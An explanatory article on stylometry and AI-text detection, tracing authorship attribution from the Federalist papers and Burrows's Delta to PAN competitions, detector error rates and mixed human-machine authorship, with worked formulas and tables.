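# Telling AI-written from human-written text by style and consistency

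## How writing style came to be used as evidence of authorship

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, used to infer who or what wrote a text. Scholars developed it to settle disputes over who wrote anonymous essays, plays and poems, and forensic linguists later used it in police work and in court. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, editors, teachers and investigators have also asked whether a person wrote a doubtful text at all.

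In an imaginary case, a local newspaper receives an unsigned report on the collapse of a footbridge. The tone stays level for twelve pages. The writer blames a corroded cable, fits every observation to that cause and mentions no other. Two people died, but the report expresses no anger or regret. An editor reads it and concludes that a machine wrote it.

The editor has relied on three cues: an even register, single-theory framing and a lack of emotion. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a treaty, a lab report or a chat message. Single-theory framing is the use of one explanation throughout, with no rival account or dissent. But an engineer who writes inspection reports for a living, and who is sure about the cable, might produce the same twelve pages. The editor would have to know how the engineer and the machine each usually write to choose between them,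 and has not measured this for either.

### Habits of wording

Much of writing involves choosing between equivalent wordings. Juola, in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), gives the example of a salad fork, which can be described as "to", "on" or "at" the left of the plate, or to its left side. The choice doesn't depend on dialect or meaning, but individual writers tend to settle into one wording. Many such choices involve function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers use at different rates. These words suit measurement because they are common in every text, whatever its subject, and because readers and forgers seldom notice them.

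Combinations of ordinary words can be distinctive too. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) describes the case of the Unabomber, who posted bombs to people in the United States from 1978 to 1995 and then had a 35,000-word manifesto published in the *Washington Post*. A man told the FBI that the manifesto sounded like his brother, and cited the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI found more shared wording in papers from the brother's cabin. A linguist working for the defence picked out twelve of the shared items, including "clearly", "moreover" and "presumably", and objected that anybody arguing a case might use them. The FBI then searched the internet and found about 3 million documents containing at least one of the twelve, but only 69 containing them all, and each of those was a copy of the manifesto. The search showed that the combination was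 rare, but the link to the brother still depended on the wording in his own papers.

### The *Federalist* papers

Attempts to measure style go back at least to the mid-19th century, when the logician Augustus de Morgan proposed average word length as a test of authorship. According to Juola, the test works badly because most writers are close to average and the same person uses longer words in a journal article than in a letter to a cousin.

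*Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), the study that made the field's reputation, used word counts to try to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote each of twelve disputed essays in the *Federalist*. Hamilton, Madison and John Jay had published the series anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were slow to say which essays they had written, probably because some contradicted positions they took later, and the lists that eventually appeared conflicted over the twelve.

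Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Words such as "war" were also unreliable, because their rate depends on the topic. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. The two writers' rates differed far less for most other useful words, so the method had to add up many small differences.

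The principle is easiest to follow with one word. Suppose that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. In a paper of 2,000 words the expected count, λ, is then 0.5 for Hamilton and 1 for Madison. If the word turns up at random at a steady rate, the probability of finding it exactly *x* times is

P(*x*) = e^(−λ) λ^*x* / *x*!

Four occurrences of the word have a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the count is about ten times as probable if Madison was the author. This factor of ten is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a finding is under one explanation of a text's origin than under another. When words vary independently, the analyst can multiply their ratios, and a few dozen modest ratios produce a very large one.

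In practice, Mosteller and Wallace had to estimate the rates from comparison texts, which are writings of known origin that an analyst compares with the disputed document. They had about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, and ended with 30 words that helped tell the two apart. They also found that some words come in bursts, which the simple formula above does not allow for. Using a formula that allows for bursts could cut the odds for a single paper by a factor of 22,000.

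Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after adjustments, and next weakest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. The raw odds for other papers reached millions to one, but Mosteller and Wallace did not take these literally. Their model left out what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the calculations or a Hamilton draft that Madison had heavily rewritten. Given these possibilities, even odds of thousands to one may be too high.

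A list of telltale words will nearly always work better on the texts used to choose it than on other texts. A simpler analysis in the same study gives an example. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using half of the known papers, then tested them on the other half. The words separated the two authors by 6.9 standard deviations on the first half, but by only 4.5 on the second. Words that they had suspected of depending on topic lost most of their power to distinguish the two.

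### From Jane Austen to Robert Galbraith

The literary scholar John Burrows extended the study of common words to fiction. The thirty or so most common words make up between a third and a half of Jane Austen's novels, and Burrows compared her characters using only those words. According to the London Review of Books' 1987 review of his book *Computation into Criticism*, the characters differ sharply. Lydia Bennet says "was" at eight times the rate of Mr Collins. But the characters share a pattern that would look out of place in a novel by Henry James or E. M. Forster.

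Burrows later tested whether the 150 most common words of 17th-century verse could group forty long poems by author. Seventeen of the poems were by poets with more than one work in the set, and *Textual Analysis* reports that all but four of these were grouped with work by the same poet. When Burrows split the list, a group of 69 words, including conjunctions, prepositions and intensifiers, did at least as well as the full 150. A second group, made up of articles, pronouns and common verb forms, did much worse and seemed to sort the poems by kind, such as narrative or reflective. Mosteller and Wallace had also judged pronouns and auxiliary verbs to be risky evidence. In 2002 Burrows introduced Delta, a still widely used measure of how far a document's common-word frequencies are from those of several candidate authors.

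In the early 1990s defence teams in Britain and Ireland used a method called CUSUM to argue that police officers had inserted words into confessions. The analyst plotted sentence length alongside, typically, the number of two- and three-letter words, and took any gap between the two lines as a sign of a second author. Courts accepted the method before anyone had shown that it worked on confessions of known origin, and it helped to persuade the Court of Appeal in London in 1991. Grant recounts in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that five academic studies published between 1992 and 1994 then found it seriously flawed.

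The best-known modern identification began in 2013, when an anonymous Twitter user told the *Sunday Times* that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published as the first novel of Robert Galbraith. The newspaper consulted two academics, one of whom was Juola. He compared the book with one novel each by Rowling, Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He cut it into 11 sections and, using four different features in turn, worked out which of the four novels each section most resembled.

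| Feature | Nearest novelist, by number of sections |
|---|---|
| Word lengths | Rowling 6, James 5 |
| 100 most common words | Rowling 4, McDermid 4, James and Rendell 3 between them |
| Groups of four adjacent characters | McDermid 8, Rowling 3 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | Rowling 9, McDermid 2 |

McDermid was the closest match on character groups alone, but Rowling was the only candidate to come first or second on every feature. Juola put the chance of a random author doing so at one in sixteen, but acknowledged that this figure assumes the four tests are independent, which is very unlikely for tests on the same book. He also made clear that he had only found the most likely of four people, and one of them would have come out nearest even if someone else had written the book. A question to Rowling's agent settled the matter. Less than a day later, Rowling confirmed through a spokesman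 that she had written the book.

### Why a style is weaker than a fingerprint

Any sample of writing, as Coulthard points out, is only a small part of what its author could have written, whereas a fingerprint is the same every time and contains everything an examiner needs to identify a person. Many of the texts in criminal cases are also shorter than 200 words. Forensic linguists can make progress with so little text because other evidence has usually narrowed the candidates to a dozen or fewer.

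A writer's style also changes with genre and over a career, although Craig, in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies*, judges that writers are usually consistent enough for the differences between them to show. When Henry Fielding parodied Samuel Richardson, his use of common words shifted towards Richardson's but stayed closer to his own usual pattern. The shift was greater for the French novelist Romain Gary, who published under the name Émile Ajar in the 1970s. The second Ajar novel had a common-word profile distinct from that of his other work. Craig agrees, with qualifications, with Samuel Johnson, who believed that everyone has a distinctive style but that "a man must write a great deal" to make it plain.

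Editors also leave traces in a text. When Hamilton prepared a book edition of the *Federalist*, he added a "whilst" to No. 51, one of the disputed papers. "Whilst" was one of the words that marked Madison's writing. The odds for that paper were strong enough that the added word did not change the result, but a few such changes could do so in a short or heavily edited text.

Linguists disagree about why function words distinguish writers. The usual explanation is that people choose them without conscious attention. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, finds this inadequate, because the author of a carefully edited text has probably reread every word many times, and because an unconscious habit need not be unique. He argues that authors write in subtly different registers even when they write for the same purpose. He tested this on 130 *Daily Telegraph*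 columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, both conservative members of the House of Lords of similar age and education. A standard stylometric analysis and an analysis designed to detect registers both separated the two men, in nearly the same way. Two columnists are limited evidence for a general theory. But if Grieve is right, an analyst who compares a report with its suspected author's emails may be measuring how reports differ from emails rather than whether the same person wrote both.

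### When the writer may be a machine

A large language model is a program that calculates the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. To produce an answer, it picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gives higher probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of existing writing. They then usually train it further to produce the kinds of answers that people or other programs rate highly.

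Either stage of training could give a model regular habits. The first rewards wording that is common across many writers, and the second rewards whatever style the raters liked. Because a model uses the same parameters for every answer, one preference can recur across millions of texts. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reports that by default models drift towards "average" patterns and use more standard grammar than people do. He adds that a prompt or a few writing samples can move them away from those defaults, and that some newer models had already come closer to human writing than their predecessors. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, observes that genre, age, education, native language and editing all affect how people write, so there is no single human style to compare with a machine one.

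An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Some detectors use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to label. An imaginary detector, run on 100 texts of each kind, might give these results:

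| Texts | Labelled as AI-written | Not labelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written | 5 | 95 | False-positive rate: 5% |
| 100 AI-written | 80 | 20 | False-negative rate: 20% |

Here 80 of the 85 labels are correct, but that proportion would fall if AI-written texts were rarer among those examined.

Detecting machine text, naming an author and counting authors are different tasks. Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and plenty of writing by both, and their method could only return one of those two names. Counting authors calls for style change detection, which means finding the points in a document where the writing style, and so perhaps the author, changes. This can succeed without identifying anybody. The answer to one of these tasks does not settle the others. For example, a report by five engineers may have one even style because a strict editor Revised it, and a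 single engineer may write half of a report and generate the rest.

The newspaper editor took the evenness of the footbridge report as proof that a machine wrote it, though evenness might have had some bearing on the number of writers. Even a reliable finding that the prose resembles machine output would not establish how the report was written. Schnell argues that classifying a text, tracing the process behind it and certifying that a particular person wrote it require different kinds of evidence. To certify who wrote the report, the editor would need something from outside the text, such as drafts or a confirmation like Rowling's.

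## Setting out the possible origins of a document

The editor who received the footbridge report considered only two origins, a person or a machine. Suppose an engineer inspected the bridge, wrote twelve rough pages and asked a chatbot to tidy the English. Either answer would be partly right but misleading. The editor might conclude from "a machine wrote it" that nobody looked at the cable, or from "a person wrote it" that the engineer wrote every sentence, when many came from a model.

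Such cases are common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to work on the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it. Statistics on AI writing often don't separate these uses from writing a text from scratch. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate therefore includes pages with human-written text that a language model only revised.

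### Seven origins

An examiner should start with at least seven possibilities:

- One person wrote the document.
- A team wrote it, with different members writing different parts.
- A team wrote it and one editor smoothed the prose.
- A language model wrote it from a prompt.
- A person wrote it and a language model polished it.
- A language model wrote it and a person edited the result.
- A person wrote some passages and a language model wrote others.

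These can also combine, as when each of five engineers has a chatbot polish one chapter.

Thai and colleagues distinguish two ways in which human and machine writing mix. In the first, a person writes one paragraph and asks a model for the next, so there is a boundary for an examiner to find. In the second, a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, perhaps replacing every word with a synonym. The wording then comes from the model and the ideas from the person throughout, so there is no boundary, and it makes little sense to ask who wrote a particular sentence.

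*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these histories in terms of a creator, who supplies the ideas and their order, and an editor, who controls the wording. Li and colleagues looked for traces of the creator in the logical relations between clauses. Human texts used more attribution (reporting who said something), while AI texts used more elaboration and cause. They then compared how often each relation occurred in different versions of a text, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Human texts averaged 0.92 against their AI-polished versions and 0.84 against versions that a model wrote outright. AI texts averaged 0.95 against versions altered to look human. So the creator's structure tends to survive editing, but individual texts varied by around 0.1 either side of these averages, which is too much overlap for the comparison to determine the origin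 of a single report.

### From a pair of texts to a single text

PAN, a workshop series on authorship analysis, has run competitions since 2007. For PAN's first competition on AI text, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) ranks the possible problems from easiest to hardest, leaving out mixed authorship. PAN used the same ranking in 2025.

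| Level | What the examiner has | What the examiner must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two texts | One human and one machine text |
| 2 | Two texts | As level 1, or both by the same person |
| 3 | Two texts | As level 1, or both by a machine |
| 4 | Two texts | As level 1, or both by the same person, or both by a machine |
| 5 | Two texts | As level 1, or both by the same person, or by two different people |
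| 6 | Two texts | All the combinations above |
| 7 | One text | A human or a machine text |

At level 1 a detector only has to rank the two texts. Most of the 2024 entries scored each text separately for how machine-like it was and labelled the one with the lower score human, so a text scoring 0.6 would be labelled human if the other scored 0.7. This can work even with a detector that gives high scores to all formal prose, because the bias affects both texts.

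An examiner who has only a single text, with a score of 0.6, has to decide whether that score is high. That depends on how human texts of the same kind usually score, which a companion text would have helped to show. Bevendorff and colleagues called judging a single text without a reference an open problem and the most difficult form of the task. It is also the usual situation outside competitions, since an unsigned report rarely comes with a machine-written counterpart. When there is a suspected author, comparison texts by that author can partly make up for the missing companion text.

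PAN moved to single texts in 2025. The best entry had a mean score of 0.99 out of 1 on texts written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, but entries did much worse in a separate contest on texts of mixed origin.

### Six degrees of collaboration

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes subtask 2 of the 2025 competition, in which entrants had to sort texts into six classes of human-AI collaboration. The organisers assembled more than half a million examples, about 141,000 of which formed the final test, and received 21 detectors. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.48 for the organisers' baseline, an older language model trained on the same examples.

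F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's labels for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts in that class that the detector finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The winning detector labelled 25,908 test texts as fully human and was right about 21,626 of them, a precision of 83%. The test contained 34,509 fully human texts, so recall was 63%. The F1 for that class was therefore 0.72. The overall F1 of 0.65 is the plain average across the six classes, so the smallest class counts as much as the largest.

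| True origin | Test texts | Winner's recall | Winner's most frequent wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 34,509 | 63% | Human, then machine-polished (33%) |
| Human, then machine-polished | 43,154 | 85% | Machine, then machine-humanized (6%) |
| Machine, then machine-humanized (reworded by a model to look human) | 25,234 | 68% | Human, then machine-polished (24%) |
| Begun by a human, continued by a machine | 22,802 | 74% | Machine, then machine-humanized (13%) |
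| Deeply mixed passages | 12,500 | 95% | Human, then machine-polished (2%) |
| Machine, then human-edited | 2,557 | 2% | Human, then machine-polished (39%) |

The top row shows the most worrying error for an honest writer. The winner labelled a third of the fully human texts as machine-polished, and in a school or newsroom that label could amount to an accusation.

The winning entry found only 61 of the 2,557 machine texts that people had edited, and every entry found fewer than 10% of them. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that human edits often obscure a text's machine origin. A shortage of examples probably contributed too, since the training data contained 1,368 such texts and 95,398 machine-polished ones.

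The 95% for deeply mixed passages is less impressive than it looks, because all the test texts in that class came from one collection. Its makers had joined blocks of human and machine sentences in a few fixed patterns, with at most two changes of author. Results also varied greatly with the kind of document. The winner was right on 97% of one set of peer reviews, but on only 40% of a set from the organisers' own everyday use of AI, which included emails, letters and reports.

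The six classes omit text written by AI alone and do not distinguish one human author from several. These are still PAN's latest results on collaboration because the workshop did not repeat the subtask (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*).

### Measuring how much a model contributed

A detector can also estimate how much AI has edited a text, instead of assigning the text to a class. Thai and colleagues had language models edit human texts from before the chatbot era, using 303 instructions, and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. They then trained their detector, EditLens, to predict that difference from the edited version alone, since an examiner seldom has the original.

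The score rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model edited a human text. It hardly changed when a model edited an AI-written text, and it fell in 89% of cases when people edited AI text. A middling score can therefore come from a human draft that a model rewrote or an AI draft that a person revised.

Thai and colleagues also used the score to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. EditLens had an F1 of 0.90, and the best rival had 0.73. Its F1 fell to 0.87 on emails, which were absent from the training data, and to 0.85 on the output of an unfamiliar model. These figures aren't directly comparable with PAN's 0.65, because there were only three classes and most of the test texts came from the same process as the training texts. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector. *EditLens* also doesn't establish how regular the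 traces of editing are. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited as in human text, but finds no consistent overall style in AI-edited text.

A single score also conceals how the editing was distributed. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split it into two parts:

S = Q × M

Here Q is the share of words that the editing changed, M is the average size of the change to those words, and S is the overall amount of editing. Light changes to 80% of the words, averaging 0.25, give an S of 0.2, and so does heavy rewriting of 25% of the words, averaging 0.8. An engineer who had a whole report proofread could therefore get the same S as one who had only the conclusions rewritten.

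Bao and colleagues found that S stayed nearly unchanged when one person edited another's writing. If that holds for long reports, S could help determine whether a human editor or a chatbot smoothed a team's draft, but it would not show that a team had been involved.

Most of these experiments used texts that researchers had produced by giving a model a single instruction. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, instead recorded people as they wrote, logging every edit and prompt. Their collection, AITDNA, contains 362 texts by 99 writers, who could ask a model to continue or revise any passage. On average, a model had produced about half of each text, and each text had 23 boundaries between human and machine wording. The texts averaged 459 words, so authorship changed about every 20 words. An examiner who looks only for a few long machine passages would miss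 this pattern.

Even with a complete log of how a text was written, whether it counts as AI-generated depends on how much model-written text the definition allows. If a model produced 30% of the words, the text is AI-generated under a 10% limit but human-written under a 50% limit. Dycke and colleagues tested ten detectors using the 50% limit. Seven of the eight freely available detectors flagged at least 95% of the texts below it as AI-generated, while the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram flagged 12% and 16%.

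Some rules depend on what the writer asked the AI to do, such as a university policy that allows help with language but not with ideas. Both commercial detectors did badly when Dycke and colleagues tested them against a rule of this kind. The evidence of whether a writer followed such a rule is in the prompt, which a finished document does not normally contain.

### Which origins fit the footbridge report?

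The table below lists, for each possible origin, what an editor would expect to find in a technical report. These expectations are based on reasoning, and nobody has measured how often they hold.

| Origin | Even register? | One explanation throughout? | Little emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Yes, from a practised report writer | Yes, if the writer is sure of the cause | Yes, by convention |
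| A team | Less likely, unless members share a house style | Yes, if they agree | Yes, by convention |
| A team smoothed by one editor | Yes | Yes, if they agree or the editor removes dissent | Yes |
| AI alone | Yes, unless the prompt asks for variety | Yes, if the prompt supplies one cause | Yes, unless the prompt asks for feeling |
| Human text polished by AI | Yes | Yes, if the draft has one | Yes, if the draft is restrained |
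| AI text edited by a person | Yes, if the edits are light | Yes, unless the person adds a rival | Yes, unless the person adds feeling |
| Human and AI passages mixed | Less likely, unless both keep to report style | Yes, if the person directs the model | Yes, by convention |

We would expect all three features from five of the seven origins, and the other two can produce them. Detectors can even give text by a human team some probability of being machine-written. In the 2025 competition, most entries did so for an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty, the 1992 agreement that created the European Union.

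The corroded cable explanation could have ended up in the report in several ways. An engineer might have found the cable, a team might have settled on the explanation after an argument that the final draft leaves out, or someone might have typed it into a prompt. Any of these could produce a twelve-page report that considers no other explanation.

If a practised engineer would produce all three cues in 60% of such reports and a model in 80%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so the cues would be very weak evidence against a human author.

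## Comparing a document's style with known texts

The editor with the footbridge report can measure its style instead of relying on a general impression. The procedure has five steps: collect comparison texts, count features in every text, put the counts on a common scale, calculate how far the disputed document is from each possible source, and test the procedure on texts of known origin. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong answer that looks certain.

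### Choosing the comparison texts

Comparison texts should match the disputed document in genre, topic, length and date. The editor would want inspection reports that the suspected engineer wrote around the same time, and reports that a language model wrote from a similar brief.

Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, examined comparisons between poorly matched texts. They used 1,109 Congressional Research Service reports on American law, each naming a single analyst as its author, so they could check their results. They counted groups of three adjacent characters and plotted reports with similar counts close together. Among 167 short reports in one standard format, the three most prolific analysts formed separate clusters. When they added the other formats, several analysts split into two or more clusters, probably because short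 and long reports use different templates and stock wording. Without the names, an examiner might have mistaken one analyst for two people.

Topic is harder to control, because people specialise. One analyst, Keith Bea, wrote 27 of his 29 short reports about emergencies and disasters, so a program that seemed to recognise Bea might only have recognised the subject. To check, Iakovlev and Littvay looked at analysts who had written on several topics. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of character groups, reports had an average similarity of 0.83 to the same analyst's work on other topics and 0.72 to other analysts' work on the same topic. Style mattered more than topic here, though these averages don't measure how often a single report would be attributed to the wrong person.

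Short texts give unstable counts. Burrows developed his Delta measure for texts of about 1,500 words or more, and Iakovlev and Littvay had to combine tweets in batches of 50 to get steady results from Delta. A twelve-page report is long enough, but most emails and press statements are not.

Heavy editing can also remove the differences the method relies on. Iakovlev and Littvay could distinguish some of the staff who drafted reports for Hungary's ombudsman, though every report appeared under the ombudsman's name. They found no separate speechwriters in the scripted speeches of Donald Trump or in those of Viktor Orbán, where several people may have worked on each text and the speaker changed it again in delivery.

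### Counting features

Many analysts count the most frequent words in the collection, usually between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). The list can include names, which differ greatly between texts for reasons unrelated to style. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) therefore leaves out pronouns and any word that occurs in too few of the texts. In the footbridge case, the editor should drop "cable" because its frequency depends on the topic, as that of "war" did in the *Federalist*.

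Formatting can also be mistaken for style. In the 2016 US election campaign, Trump usually tweeted from an Android phone and his staff from an iPhone. Iakovlev and Littvay scored how well character groups separated the tweets from the two phones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.21 for the original tweets but 0.08 without links and hashtags. Most of the apparent difference between the writers came from the staff's habit of posting links and slogans.

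### Burrows's Delta

Raw counts are not directly comparable, because common words vary by larger amounts than rare ones. If one text has 14 more uses of "the" per thousand words than another, the difference may be unremarkable, while a difference of four in "but" could be large. Analysts deal with this by converting each rate to a z-score:

z = (*f* − μ) / σ

Here *f* is the word's rate in one text, μ is its average rate across the comparison collection, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies between texts. A z-score of 1 means the word's rate in the text is one standard deviation above average.

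Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference of z-scores between two texts, or between a text and a candidate's combined writings. For *n* words,

Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / *n*

where z is the score in the disputed text and z′ the score for the candidate. A smaller Delta means a closer match.

Suppose the editor compares the footbridge report with the engineer's earlier reports and with reports by a language model. The rates below are invented and are per thousand words.

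| Word | Collection average (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Disputed report | Engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 70 | 10 | 80 | 78 | 66 |
| of | 36 | 6 | 39 | 42 | 45 |
| but | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The disputed report's z-score for "the" is (80 − 70) / 10 = 1. The engineer's is 0.8 and the model's is −0.4, so the report's score differs from theirs by 0.2 and 1.4 respectively. The differences for the other words are calculated in the same way.

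| Word | z, disputed | z, engineer | z, model | Difference from engineer | Difference from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| of | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| but | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Delta (mean)** | | | | **0.4** | **0.8** |

The report is closer to the engineer's writing, although its rate of "but" matches the model's exactly.

This result depends on the collection as well as on the three sources. If "but" had hardly varied in the editor's collection, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the engineer's difference for "but" would rise from 0.5 to 2, and the engineer's Delta from 0.4 to 0.9. The model's Delta would stay at 0.8, making the model the closer match. When Delta uses several hundred words, a single word rarely has this much influence, but a badly matched collection can distort many standard deviations at once.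 An editor can guard against this by splitting Delta into the contributions of individual words, as *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) does. In the first calculation, "the" supplies 1.4 of the model's total difference of 2.4, so the editor might check whether the house style for reports affects the use of "the".

A Delta of 0.4 is not a probability. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* proposes a way to turn distances into probabilities:

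P(candidate) = e^(−*c*Δ) / (sum of e^(−*c*Δ) over all candidates)

The constant *c* determines how strongly the formula favours the nearest candidate. With the original Deltas of 0.4 and 0.8, the engineer's probability is 60% if *c* is 1 and 88% if *c* is 5. The analyst has to choose *c* by testing it on texts of known origin. Like Juola's test of four novelists, the formula considers only the listed candidates.

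### Testing on texts of known origin

Before trusting the result, the editor should remove some known texts from the collection, treat them as disputed and count how often the procedure gives the right answer. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) cites a 2009 survey that described attribution as broadly solved for a fixed list of candidates with plenty of text by each. The survey described attribution as harder when the author may be missing from the list, the known texts may belong to another genre, or the disputed text may be very short. The test should reproduce whichever of these difficulties the real case has.

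An examiner should also fix the method in advance, because small technical choices can change the result. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tried several versions of Delta on human and machine-written Russian diaries. They scored how well the resulting groups matched the texts' true origins, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Classic Delta scored 0.53. Replacing its distance formula with one based on the angle between two frequency profiles cut the score to 0.12, but applying the angle-based formula to three-word sequences raised it to 0.70. An examiner who tried all three on a disputed diary and reported only the preferred result could seriously mislead readers.

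### Stories by people and by language models

O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied classic Delta to short stories, using the 100 most common words. People recruited online wrote 250 of the stories, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Meta's Llama 3-70B wrote 50. All were responses to two prompts about someone falling in love with an artificial human, which kept the subject nearly constant.

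Stories by the same model clustered tightly, and GPT-4's were more alike than GPT-3.5's. The human stories were much more spread out. A few GPT-3.5 stories fell among the human ones, but O'Sullivan concluded that the models could not yet write creative prose statistically indistinguishable from a person's.

The human stories came from many writers and the machine stories from three models, so we would expect more spread among the human stories anyway. One person's stories might cluster tightly too. The stories were only 150 to 500 words long, far below the length for which Burrows designed Delta. O'Sullivan reports clusters but no error rate, so the study doesn't show how often the method would misplace a single story. He warns against using stylometry as the sole basis for accusing a student, partly because students' styles change as they learn.

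### Fourteen features and eight models

A much larger study, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, does give error rates. Shan, Lee and Hao compared 4,998 human texts with 39,916 by eight freely downloadable models, measuring 14 features of each text. The texts came from five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow instructions, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories.

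| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Lexical diversity, lexical density (share of content words), share of long words |
| Length | Number of words, number of sentences, words per sentence |
| Characters | Shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation |
| Grammar | Deepest level of nesting in any sentence |
| Spread of word use | Entropy, burstiness (how unevenly the text uses its words) |
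| Readability | Two formulas that estimate the schooling a reader needs |

They then trained linear classifiers, which are among the simplest programs for sorting texts. Each classifier multiplies the standardised features by weights, adds the results to get a sum *s*, and converts it to a probability that the text is AI-generated:

P(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training chooses the weights that best separate the known human and AI texts. Shan and colleagues used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. They measured accuracy on texts they had kept out of training.

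| Texts used for training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight models, all five domains | 91.7% |
| One domain at a time | 92.6% (abstracts) to 95.8% (stories) |
| One model at a time, except GPT-oss-120B | 92.5% to 99.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 79.45% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (smaller extra test) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (smaller extra test) | 78.6% |

The weak results for the last three models matter most to an examiner, who can rarely choose which model a suspect used. At 79.45% accuracy, about one label in five is wrong. GPT-oss-120B became easier to recognise when Shan and colleagues considered one domain at a time, with accuracy ranging from 84.2% on abstracts to 95.7% on stories. This further supports using comparison texts of the same genre as the document.

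Two features separated human and AI text most consistently. The first, lexical diversity, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cable failed because the cable was corroded" has six different words out of eight, so its lexical diversity is 0.75. The second, entropy, measures how evenly a text spreads its use across its vocabulary:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*)

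where *p*(*w*) is the share of the text that consists of the word *w*. The example sentence has an entropy of 2.5 bits, and eight different words would give 3 bits.

Shan and colleagues found that AI texts were individually less repetitive than human texts, contrary to what people often expect. On average, the AI texts were about two standard deviations above the human texts in lexical diversity and one above in entropy. This is compatible with O'Sullivan's result, because a model can use varied words within each story but much the same mixture in every story.

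Lexical diversity and entropy both depend on text length. A long text has to repeat words such as "the", which lowers its lexical diversity, and a short one has room for fewer different words, which limits its entropy. Shan and colleagues therefore divided the texts into four groups by length and trained a new classifier on each. Accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 95.3%, and lexical diversity was the most useful feature in every group, so length alone does not explain the result.

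However, the pattern may not hold in other collections. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, give average lexical diversity for three others. The AI texts had a higher average than the human texts in one (0.590 against 0.555), a lower average in another (0.608 against 0.626) and the same average in the third. Whether the AI or human texts had higher entropy also varied between collections. These averages don't correct for length, but an examiner could not safely treat a varied vocabulary as a sign of AI in a new kind of document.

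The most useful features also differed between models. For GPT-oss-120B, burstiness ranked first and lexical diversity was not among the top five. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of consonants ranked first. An examiner who doesn't know which model to suspect therefore can't tell which features to weight most heavily.

### Why AI editing leaves a different trace

Shan and colleagues also had three of the models edit human texts, following 31 instructions such as "Paraphrase this", and analysed 273,420 edited versions. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations of the change, but lowered entropy by 0.28. If editing were a weaker form of generation, both should have risen.

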